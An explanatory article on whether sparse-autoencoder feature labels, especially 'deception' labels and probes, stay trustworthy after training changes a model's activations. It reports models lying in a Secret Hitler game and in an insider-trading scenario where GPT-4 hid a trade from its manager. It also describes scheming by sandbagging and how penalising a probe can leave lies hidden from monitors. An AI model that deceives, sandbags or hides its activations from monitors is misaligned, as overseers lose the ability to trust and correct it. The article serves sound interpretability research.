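# How far feature labels can be trusted when training changes a model's activations

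## What a feature label is and how it can be wrong

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model computes a great many intermediate numbers before writing each word. Training determines how the model computes these numbers, and nobody assigns them meanings. Over the past few years, researchers have learned to break them into pieces and give each piece a short description in ordinary words, called a feature label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception".

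Much of the interest in feature labels comes from AI safety. A model can deceive its users without showing it in its text, so a reliable "deception" label on its internal state would be very useful. But other language models write most of these labels, from a limited sample of text, for one version of one model. Developers often train that model further, and whether a label still fits the changed activations depends partly on what it originally described.

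### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation*. In Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, the list has 1,152 entries and there are 26 layers. A single entry is usually impossible to interpret because it rises for several unrelated kinds of text. The standard explanation is that a model stores a concept as a direction (a fixed pattern across all the entries) and fits in more directions than it has entries by letting them overlap a little. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this explanation to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet.

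A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Write $x$ for the activation. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The weights $e_i$ and the bias $b_i$ come from training. Most strengths turn out to be zero, and the whole list of them is the sparse code. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from that code:

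$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. The directions together make up the dictionary. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over a great many activations:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and it is what keeps the code sparse.

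Suppose a model's activations have only two entries, and an SAE has three features, labelled "courts", "money" and "contracts", with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their encoder weights are (1, −1), (−1.5, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and every bias and the constant are zero. A sentence about a lease produces the activation (3.1, 3.9). Before the cut-off at zero, the feature strengths are −0.8, −0.75 and 4.98, so the sparse code is (0, 0, 4.98) and only "contracts" is on. The decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), with a squared error of 0.02. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.50 and the total loss is 0.52. Using "courts" at 3.1 and "money" at 3.9 would rebuild the activation exactly, but the total loss would be higher, at 0.70, because of the larger penalty.

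Real dictionaries are much larger, and so are their errors. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features could miss up to 35% of it. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each common SAE design assumes a certain geometry (for instance, that a flat boundary can separate one concept from the rest) and misses concepts that lack it. A concept one cares about may therefore have no feature at all.

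### How a feature gets its label

A trained SAE's features are numbered but not named. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is number 31164353 in a dictionary of about 34 million, too many for people to label by hand. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the method that most later work builds on. GPT-4 wrote and scored a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. Neurons are units of the network itself rather than SAE directions, but the same method works on SAE features. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored badly.

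Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version for SAEs. They ran the model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they took forty 32-token excerpts, marked the tokens that activated it and how strongly, and had another model, Llama 3.1 70B, concisely describe what the excerpts had in common. A million descriptions cost about $200. Finally, they measured how well a scoring model could predict, from each description alone, where the feature would be active in other excerpts.

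Labels can be scored in several ways. In *simulation*, OpenAI's original method, the scoring model predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In *detection*, the scoring model is given a mix of excerpts that do and do not activate the feature, and identifies the ones that should. *Fuzzing* applies the same kind of test to individual marked tokens. EleutherAI, the research group behind the open pipeline, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, since it covers many false cases as well as every real one, and simulation tends to miss this error. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

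A feature's label depends on which excerpts it was written from. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the strongest activations are specific but fit weak activations poorly, while descriptions written from the whole range can be so broad that they mean very little. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a harmless example. Its strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges and monuments. If a "deception" feature has a similar tail, a moderate activation may reflect something related to deception but not deception itself.

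Most people who use labels take them from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia's default labels come from GPT-4o-mini, and it also offers better ones from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stronger model probably improves the wording, but it does not by itself add evidence that is missing from the excerpts.

### What a good score leaves open

The score can miss a label's errors in rare contexts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron is active only on "2000". OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. It can reveal the mistake only if at least one random excerpt contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of drawing at least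 one is $1-(1-p)^5$, or roughly $5p$ for small $p$. If $p$ is 0.001, this half-wrong label gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues then wrote their own test sentences for 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active in 64% of the sentences that fitted its label, and the label fitted 50% of the sentences in which the neuron was active. The original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the new test results, so they were essentially useless for ranking these high-scoring labels. The neurons were from GPT-2 XL, and SAE features do better on the usual scores, but the sampling has the same gap. This matters for safety because web text very rarely includes a model deceiving its own operator.

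A feature can score high without reflecting anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and in many settings got label scores similar to those for trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the real model and randomised parts of the SAE. These partly randomised SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Text has many regularities of its own, and a random direction can pick up some of them.

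The test also doesn't measure a feature's causal role. The score concerns which texts turn a feature on, and OpenAI pointed out that the method leaves out the neuron's downstream effect on the output. The score also applies only to the version of the model on which it was measured. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar text because they only capture a correlation, and this concern applies more strongly when the model itself has changed.

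### Monitors, error rates and steering

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labelled examples. It is the simplest way to read a concept from activations, and it needs no SAE. To build a probe for lying, a researcher collects activations from a few hundred honest answers and a few hundred lies, fits a rule that separates the two groups, and applies the rule to new answers. A *monitor* is any procedure that scores a concept from activations. Examples include the lying probe, the strength of an SAE feature labelled "deception", and an activation verbalizer, which is a language model trained to describe an activation in plain text.

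Suppose a monitor checks 100 lies and 1,000 honest answers, and flags 80 of the lies and 30 of the honest answers. Its *true positive rate* is 80% and its *false positive rate* is 3%. Even with these rates, most of the answers it flags can be honest if lies are rare. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, then in 100,000 answers the monitor flags about 80 lies and 3,000 honest answers, so fewer than 3% of the flagged answers are lies.

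Both rates depend on where one sets the alarm threshold. The *AUC*, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly picked lie scores higher than a randomly picked honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't change if further training lowers every score by the same amount, but the old threshold starts to miss lies.

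*Steering* tests what a feature does by changing the model's activation and comparing the output before and after. In the notation of *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do SAE research, the activation $h$ becomes $h + \alpha d_f$, where $d_f$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature. A related test, ablation, sets the feature's strength to zero. For example, in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) asked three small models questions like "what fascinates you?" Each model tends to answer such questions in its own narrow stock vocabulary. Suppressing a single feature cut that vocabulary to between 9% and 40% of its usual rate, depending on the model.

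### Four ways a label can fail

A feature label can be inaccurate in at least four ways. It can be mistaken, topical, stale or inert, and each needs a different repair.

A *mistaken* label was wrong from the start. Often the feature fails to activate on texts that fit its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model the texts that activate a feature, had it write ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with label scores of 0.9 or more, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of a sample of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine activating texts, so poorly written new texts don't explain the failures. Six per cent is a small share, but the study had to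 leave out features too rare to supply enough examples, and those are probably the ones of most interest here.

Absorption is one known cause of a feature staying off when its concept is present. A "maths" feature can stay off when a narrower "algebra" feature is on, because the sparsity penalty favours using one feature over two. A general "deception" feature might stay off in the same way when a more specific feature is on. This kind of failure can occur even when a feature's direction matches the concept almost exactly. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested SAE features with such matches on artificial data in which the true concepts were known. The share of these features that never came on when the concept was present was 9% in a well-trained SAE and up to 77% in a degraded one.

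A *topical* label fits text about a concept but fails for the act itself. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Labelling can easily confuse these because deception in web text is mostly described, as in novels and fraud reports. A feature that tracks such descriptions will be labelled "deception" with an excellent score, yet may be inactive while the model itself lies, as *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports from a game that rewards lying. More excerpts of the same sort will not fix the label, which can only be corrected with examples of actual lying.

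A label is *stale* when the model has since changed how it encodes the concept. In the toy example above, suppose further training changes the activation for the same lease sentence from (3.1, 3.9) to (3.9, 3.1). The two activations still point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Yet the old encoder now gives (0.8, 0, 4.82). The feature labelled "courts" now activates on a sentence that is no more about courts than before, and the squared error rises from 0.02 to 0.61.

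Something like this happens in real models. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task and passed the activations through an SAE made for the original model. At a late layer, the similarity before and after fine-tuning was 0.960 for the raw activations but only 0.557 for the sparse codes. At an early layer, the codes had a similarity of 0.874. High similarity between raw activations is therefore no evidence that the features are unchanged. The drop in the codes doesn't quite prove that the labels became wrong, because some features may have changed strength as the model came to process the text differently. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, found that as a model trains repeatedly on its own output, an unchanged SAE fits it increasingly poorly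 compared with a twin model trained on real text.

Neither study used a monitor in training. A change in activations under those conditions is called *representation drift*. *Training pressure*, by contrast, is any reward, penalty or selection that depends, even indirectly, on a monitor's output. Pressure can lead to *obfuscated activations*, on which a monitor scores a concept low although the concept is plainly present in what the model does. Suppose a customer-service model tells people their refund is on its way when its own log shows no refund, and a probe catches these statements. The developers penalise the model whenever the probe goes off. Afterwards the false statements continue, but the probe stays near zero. Drift could produce the same reading by accident, so the developers cannot tell from the reading alone which has happened.

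A label is *inert* when the feature is active in the right places, but changing the feature does not have the effect that the label suggests. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that is strongly active on the word "primary". Turned up high, it makes the model repeat "school", as though finishing the phrase. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe an odder case in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. One feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that most activate it are disclaimers in which an AI explains that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. When the feature was turned up to a moderate strength, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher (fully coherent only in a minority of samples) instead of giving more disclaimers. At a high strength, the disclaimers disappeared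 completely.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why observing activations cannot settle such questions. Let $F(x)$ be some output of the model, such as the log-probability of an answer, as a function of the activation $x$. Let $x_1$ be one of the observed activations, and let $\zeta$ be a vector at right angles to every difference between observed activations. The function $F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_1)$ then agrees with $F$ on every observed text, but its response to an edit $u$ differs by $u\cdot\zeta$. If $u$ points even slightly outside the span of those differences, $\zeta$ can be chosen to make $u\cdot\zeta$ any number. Two models could therefore give identical outputs on all the observed data and respond to steering in opposite ways.

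With access to the weights, one can compute the local effect directly as the gradient of $F$. When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91–97% of the cases with any effect. Predictions from the observed association were right in 17–35% of those cases, which is worse than guessing, probably in part because their probe read only the last token and so predicted no change for features active earlier in the sentence.

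Some labelling methods now use a feature's effect on the output as well as what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) got the most faithful labels by combining the two, and *From Input to Output* (2026) has an agent check both. These labels are less likely to be inert, but they can go stale like any other label.

### Why labels about intentions are harder to check

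*Scheming* means hiding one's real goals from developers so as to pursue them later. For example, a model would be scheming if it deliberately answered test questions badly because it expected its developers to restrict a model that did too well. People want a label for scheming more than for any other behavior, but a label for it is also the hardest to test.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists the feature labels "Pirates and piracy across historical, modern, and digital contexts" and "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". A reader can check the first label by seeing whether the texts that activate the feature are about piracy. For the second, a reader can tell whether a text *describes* somebody misrepresenting their abilities. But whether the model itself is doing so, on purpose and for an advantage,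 depends on its beliefs and goals, which nobody can look up.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain that people normally rely on the links between beliefs, desires and actions. Anyone who knows two of them can make a fair guess at the third. An animal's desires are fairly safe to assume (food, for instance), so only its beliefs have to be worked out. With a language model, both are in doubt. If the model only talks, it is also hard to separate what it says from what it does, and so hard to catch it acting against its own words.

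Not every falsehood involves an intention to deceive. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door to play in the garden may only have learned that whining works. To find out, we would have to see whether it stops when its owner clearly doesn't believe it. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs *because of* what the other player will come to believe. Scheming is like the bluff, but many *model organisms* (models trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test their methods) look more like the dog. Smith and colleagues mention one that gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and there is little reason to think it gives them in order to make Alice believe anything.

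Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a feature label is wrong. In a test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, and assured the President that every document was safe. MASK would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction. If a "deception" feature had stayed off throughout, we couldn't tell from this example whether the label was wrong or the feature was correctly separating storytelling from deceit. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise, which looks more like a mistaken belief than a lie.

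One option is to test for deception without judging intention. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, compares what a model tells its user with the record of what it did, and expressly makes no claim about the model's subjective intent. If the model reports adding all ten files but the record supports only eight, the benchmark counts the report as a falsification. It does not count honest expressions of uncertainty as deception, or trust in a corrupted tool that the model had no reason to suspect. No such record exists for real scheming, so researchers mostly have to test a "deception" label against behavior.

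## Deception labels tested on models that lied

The most direct test of a "deception" label is to get a model to lie and see whether the feature activates. Caleb DeLeeuw and three other independent researchers tried this in *The Secret Agenda* (2025). There is no sign that the models they tested had been trained against deception features, so the results give a baseline for how well such labels work without training pressure.

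### A game that rewards lying

The researchers adapted the party game Secret Hitler. Three of the five players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader. If the players elect the Leader as president, the Fascists win immediately. The model gets a ready-made transcript that stops in the sixth round, when it is the Leader and a candidate, and two other players have just demanded to know which side it is on. It then writes its speech. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them and the new president can pardon offenders. Scoring is easy because the model has just been told its role, so a claim to be a Liberal contradicts what it was told.

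All 38 models lied at least once, but this is a weaker result than it sounds because a single lie was enough and the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. Frontier models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, lied every time. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with 2 lies in 10 trials, but most of those ten records seem to have been lost when an account was closed, so this figure is unreliable.

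One variant of the game, with factions called "Truthers" and "Liars", shows why wording is a poor guide to lying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet truthfully told the other players that it was aligned with the Liars, while Qwen2.5-72B, which secretly led the Truthers, falsely announced "I am a Liar". A feature that responds to a sentence's topic would respond almost identically to both statements.

### Which features came on

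The researchers used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and searched its feature labels for words like "deception" and "falsehood". Four of the features they found were inactive during most of the lies: 14971 ("deception and betrayal"), 6442 ("deception and manipulation"), 1741 ("falsehoods in political speech") and 10248 ("misinformation in news contexts"). Only 5665 ("secrecy in interactions") activated reliably.

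This is roughly what we would expect if the labels track the topic of the text. Gemma's lie began "Let me be unequivocally clear: I am a Liberal" and went on to praise open governance. Nothing in those words is about deceit, because a convincing lie has to sound honest. The secrecy feature, 5665, may reflect the game rather than the lie, since every player has a secret role, including those who tell the truth. Activations on honest speeches from Liberal players would settle this, but the researchers report none.

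The topical explanation doesn't fit perfectly. The transcript before the speech is full of accusations and hidden agendas, so a feature for text about deception should have activated somewhere in it. Perhaps the researchers looked only at the speech, or some of the labels are mistaken. The reported result, "dormant in most deception examples", is too imprecise to tell. An appendix even describes features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", although this may only mean that the keyword search kept finding them.

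### Turning the features up and down

The steering experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company, on which each feature has a slider from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1. The researchers renamed the factions Snails and Slugs to keep politics out of the experiments. They tried more than 100 features related to deception, identity and concealment. The Slug leader still claimed to be a Snail when "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1, and also when it was set to +1. By contrast, a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts" worked as its label suggests, and the researchers could use it to stop the model from mentioning bananas.

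The sliders worked on bananas, but bananas are a much easier target, because making a few words less likely is enough to stop a model from mentioning them. In the game, the model's role, the direct question it has to answer and the instruction to win all favour saying "Snail", and suppressing one feature removes none of them.

There were exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but it badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth. Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess guiltily, in the style of a public apology. The researchers concede that some features that seemed only to break the game may have been involved in lying.

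Another study of the same model found that some of the same features do affect truthfulness. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered random groups of two to four deception and role-play features, drawn from a set that included the "tactical deception" feature. They asked the model 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Both scores come from steered models, so most of this large gap may be due to amplification making the answers worse. The test also measured whether the model repeated misconceptions, which is different from lying to win a game.

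Failure to steer is also weak evidence that a feature doesn't track deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, studied another game in which hidden impostors have reason to deceive. They picked SAE features by comparing activations under instructions to be honest and dishonest, without relying on labels. Two of these features were good at telling impostors from other players, yet steering with them did not make the model lie less. (An impostor has a different role as well as a reason to deceive, so the features may have detected the role.)

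Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found the opposite combination in Llama 3.1 70B. At the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, a probe predicted whether the model would deceive without being told to with only 53% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Yet the directions that steered best came from that same token. Subtracting one of them turned 86% of a small set of fabricated answers into honest ones. Subtracting random directions did the same for 35%, so steering results without such a control can be misleading.

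Directions learned from examples of honesty have worked better than labelled features. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) built a game in which one of four AI agents knows which room is deadly but isn't instructed to deceive the others. Steering Qwen3.6-27B along an honesty direction cut its deceptive behavior to 0%, with 49 runs per condition. The model, game and steering method all differ from those in *The Secret Agenda*, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the problem is the particular features rather than steering in general.

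### Whether the model was really lying

*The Secret Agenda* has a more basic problem because its scenario is make-believe. The prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win", and the researchers accept that this rules out any claim about spontaneous deception. The other players are only lines in a transcript, and the speech's only real reader is the person who wrote the prompt, who already knows the model's role. A "deception" feature could therefore be correctly inactive, as in the secret service role-play that Smith and colleagues discuss.

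Probes also have trouble with role-play, even though researchers train them on examples of lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on three models that answered factual questions as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both appeared under the same character's prompt.

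Part of the reason is that the probes tracked something other than truth. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The answer "[11]" is wrong but follows the formatting instruction, while "(13)" is right but breaks it. A probe that tracks obedience instead of truth mislabels both answers. All eight probes failed at least one of three such tests. A new probe, trained on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three.

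### The insider-trading test

The other half of *The Secret Agenda* builds on an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, traded on an illegal tip and hid this from its manager. The researchers put together 149 prompts from that experiment's wording and gave them to a compressed 70B Llama model. They sorted the responses into "engagement" (the model makes the trade), "helpful" (it finds the trade but doesn't make it) and "refusal" (everything else, which was most of the responses).

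Next they took about 65,000 SAE features from each of two Llama models, 8B and 70B, and plotted the responses in two dimensions using the strengths of all the features but no labels. Engagement and refusal formed visibly separate clusters. The researchers concluded that unlabelled activations may help to assess risk where labelled features fail.

To find what separates the clusters, the researchers ranked the 8B model's features by how much their average strength differed between engagement and refusal. The top ones were "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". One would expect these features in a response that places an order but not in one that declines to, so a search for the word "quantity" might separate the two groups nearly as well.

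The 8B model's separation of the groups is also suspicious, because the 70B model wrote the responses that defined them. The 8B model's activations cannot contain the 70B model's intentions, so the text itself must have differed enough to tell the groups apart.

The groups also don't isolate deception. In the original experiment, the model lied after the trade, in its report to the manager. Here, a model that traded on the tip and openly said so would still count as engagement. A fairer test would keep the trade the same and compare reports that admit the tip with reports that hide it. It would also need an error rate on new prompts, because the 149 prompts recombine the same phrases, which makes some clustering likely whatever the model does.

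Features chosen because they differ between two groups of text often depend on a few words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, and inserted a few of the tokens associated with them into non-reasoning text. This activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Nobody has published the same check for the finance features, but it would be easy to run.

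### Features that flip under instructions to deceive

One way to keep the topic fixed is to ask about the same facts and change only the instruction. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* They showed models statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked for "True" or "False". In one prompt they told the model that it was honest and must be truthful, and in another that it was dishonest and must be deceptive. A third, neutral prompt included neither instruction. They then compared SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B at the last token before the answer.

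The truthful and neutral prompts produced nearly the same features, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in Llama. The deceptive prompt produced very different ones, and in Llama the change was sharpest between layers 10 and 16 of 32. A few features were active almost only under one prompt, such as one at layer 16 under the truthful prompt and one at layer 32 under the deceptive prompt. The team calls these "deception-associated features".

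The trouble is that the word "deceptive" is in one prompt and not in the others. A feature could flip because the model is about to give a false answer, or merely because it has read an instruction to do so. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how easily one can mistake the second for the first. Let $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ be the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. If both instructions are equally common, a detector that recognises only the instruction will agree with "the model lied" at the rate

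$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly 2.9% of the time under the truthful prompt and 89.8% under the deceptive one. If we count every wrong answer as a lie, the formula gives 93%. A feature with no information about truth could therefore look like an excellent lie detector on these data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also reports a control in which the inserted responses asserted nothing, and so could not be lies, but probes could still distinguish the two instructions.

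The experiment by Long and colleagues could provide a better test, because Mistral 7B answered 92% of the same simple statements correctly despite the deceptive prompt. If features in Mistral flip even when its answers are correct, they track the instruction, but if they flip only when the answer is false, the case for a deception feature becomes much stronger. The team analysed features only in Llama and Gemma, and did no steering or ablation.

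Features found this way may also miss part of what happens when a model lies without being told to. Luikham computed one direction for instructed deception and another for spontaneous deception. Their cosine similarity was about 0.5, far above chance (0.011), so the two have something in common. A probe trained on instructed examples reached 89% accuracy on spontaneous ones when the task was only to separate honest from deceptive answers. When the task also included separating fabrication from omission, the probe identified 16% of the spontaneous fabrications.

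### How much the features retain

Perhaps the labels fail because the SAE has lost the relevant information. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this on Gemma 2 27B. They trained the same kinds of probe once on the full activations and once on all 131,072 SAE features, using 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission, exaggeration and honest answers. Then they tested the probes on four kinds of lie from a separate benchmark. The table gives the AUC of the simplest probe. The last column estimates the best possible score, using a probe trained on half of the test set.

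| What the model lies about | Full activations | SAE features | Best case, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, e.g. whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

Probes on the SAE features did about as well as probes on the full activations, so the SAE seems to have lost little information. The team tested only one layer and ran no significance tests, so the small differences between the columns mean little. Both sets of probes did badly on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. The best-case column shows that much of the information needed to detect those lies was present, but the probes had learned the wrong signal.

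In the last row they did worse than guessing. In another model, Mistral Small 24B, the AUC on those lies was only 0.13 to 0.14, so the probe scored an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie about 87% of the time. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways. A more mundane explanation is that denying dangerous knowledge resembles an ordinary refusal, and the probe had learned to treat that style as honest.

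Labels may still be useful for shortlisting features. The lie detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) started from 1,598 features whose labels mention lying or deceit. It worked well on held-out data of the same kind, but only after training on known lies had set each feature's weight.

A probe trained on enough varied examples can even separate a lie from an honest statement in the same words. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two model organisms that both deny having a certain hidden goal, which only one of them has. The team removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. Their probe, trained on a large collection of other falsehoods, separated the two models with an AUC of 99.5% and caught 94% of the lies with a false positive rate of 3%. The models' different training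 could leave traces besides the lie itself, but the result is good evidence that activations contain some sign of lying beyond the topic of the text.

### What an inactive label means

How much should an inactive "deception" feature reassure anyone? Suppose the feature is active in a share $s$ of lies and a share $f$ of honest answers. Finding it inactive multiplies the odds that the model is lying by

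$$\frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

If the feature is active in 90% of lies and 3% of honest answers, an inactive reading lowers a 10% chance of a lie to about 1%. If it is active in only 10% of lies, the chance falls from 10% to 9.3%, too small a drop to be of much use. The four Gemma features were inactive in most of the lies. On that evidence, an inactive reading from any one of them lowers the odds of a lie by less than half.

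These numbers come from a game with few trials, and $s$ could be higher for lies told outside a game. But even a good score for a label doesn't justify assuming that $s$ is higher.

If a model lies after training and its "deception" feature stays inactive, training may have obfuscated the activations, or the feature may never have responded to lies like these. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether, before training, the feature was active when the model told the same lies and inactive when it said similar things truthfully.

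## Why activations can change while behavior stays the same

Even if a "deception" feature passes that check, further training can switch it off without making the model any more honest. This is largely because a feature label depends on one direction in the activations, while the later layers, which turn activations into words, may use several directions to produce the same behavior.

### A toy example

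Suppose an activation has two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The label's score is $x_1$, and the model gives a false answer whenever $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 3. Before training, a question produces the activation (4, 0), so the label's score is 4 and the answer is false. After training, the same question produces (0, 4). The sum is still 4, so the answer is still false, but the label's score is now 0.

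The same reasoning works for any number of entries. Let $w$ be the label's direction, scaled to length 1. Let $J$ be the matrix (called the Jacobian) that gives the effect of a small change in the activation on whatever outputs we care about. A change $n$ moves the label's score but leaves those outputs alone if

$$Jn = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w\cdot n \neq 0$$

In the example, $J$ is (1, 1), $w$ is (1, 0) and $n$ is (−4, 4). The label is safe from such changes only if $w$ is a weighted sum of the rows of $J$. With a single output, this means the behavior must depend only on the label's direction. If the false answer depended on $x_1$ alone, any change that lowered the label's score would also weaken the behavior.

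A near match gives some protection too. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between $w$ and the closest weighted sum of the rows of $J$. The shortest change that lowers the score by $s$ and leaves the outputs alone has length

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.71 and $s$ is 4, so the length is 5.7. If $c$ were 0.99, the length would be 28, seven times the length of the original activation. $J$ only describes the effects of small changes, so a change that large would probably have other effects.

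The number of rows in $J$ depends on what counts as the same behavior. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and its activations have roughly a thousand entries. If every token's probability had to stay exactly the same, there might be no suitable $n$. But the same lie can be told in different words, so keeping the model's behavior the same is a much looser requirement, and a large network has many activation entries that can vary to meet it.

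All of this assumes that the later layers stay fixed, but training usually changes them too. Suppose training swaps the two entries throughout the network, so that the earlier layers put in $x_2$ what they used to put in $x_1$, and the later layers use it from there. The outputs stay the same for every input, but the label now scores the wrong entry. This can happen even if the behavior depends on only one direction.

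### Same outputs, different internals

Swapping entries is a simple case of a general result. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, considered the last activation before a model's output, $f(x)$, and compared it with that of another model, $f'(x)$. If the two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then under a mild condition

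$$f(x) = A f'(x)$$

for some invertible matrix $A$. The information is all still there, but $A$ can move it to other directions, where an old label misses it. (Whether refitting the label then recovers it is a separate matter.)

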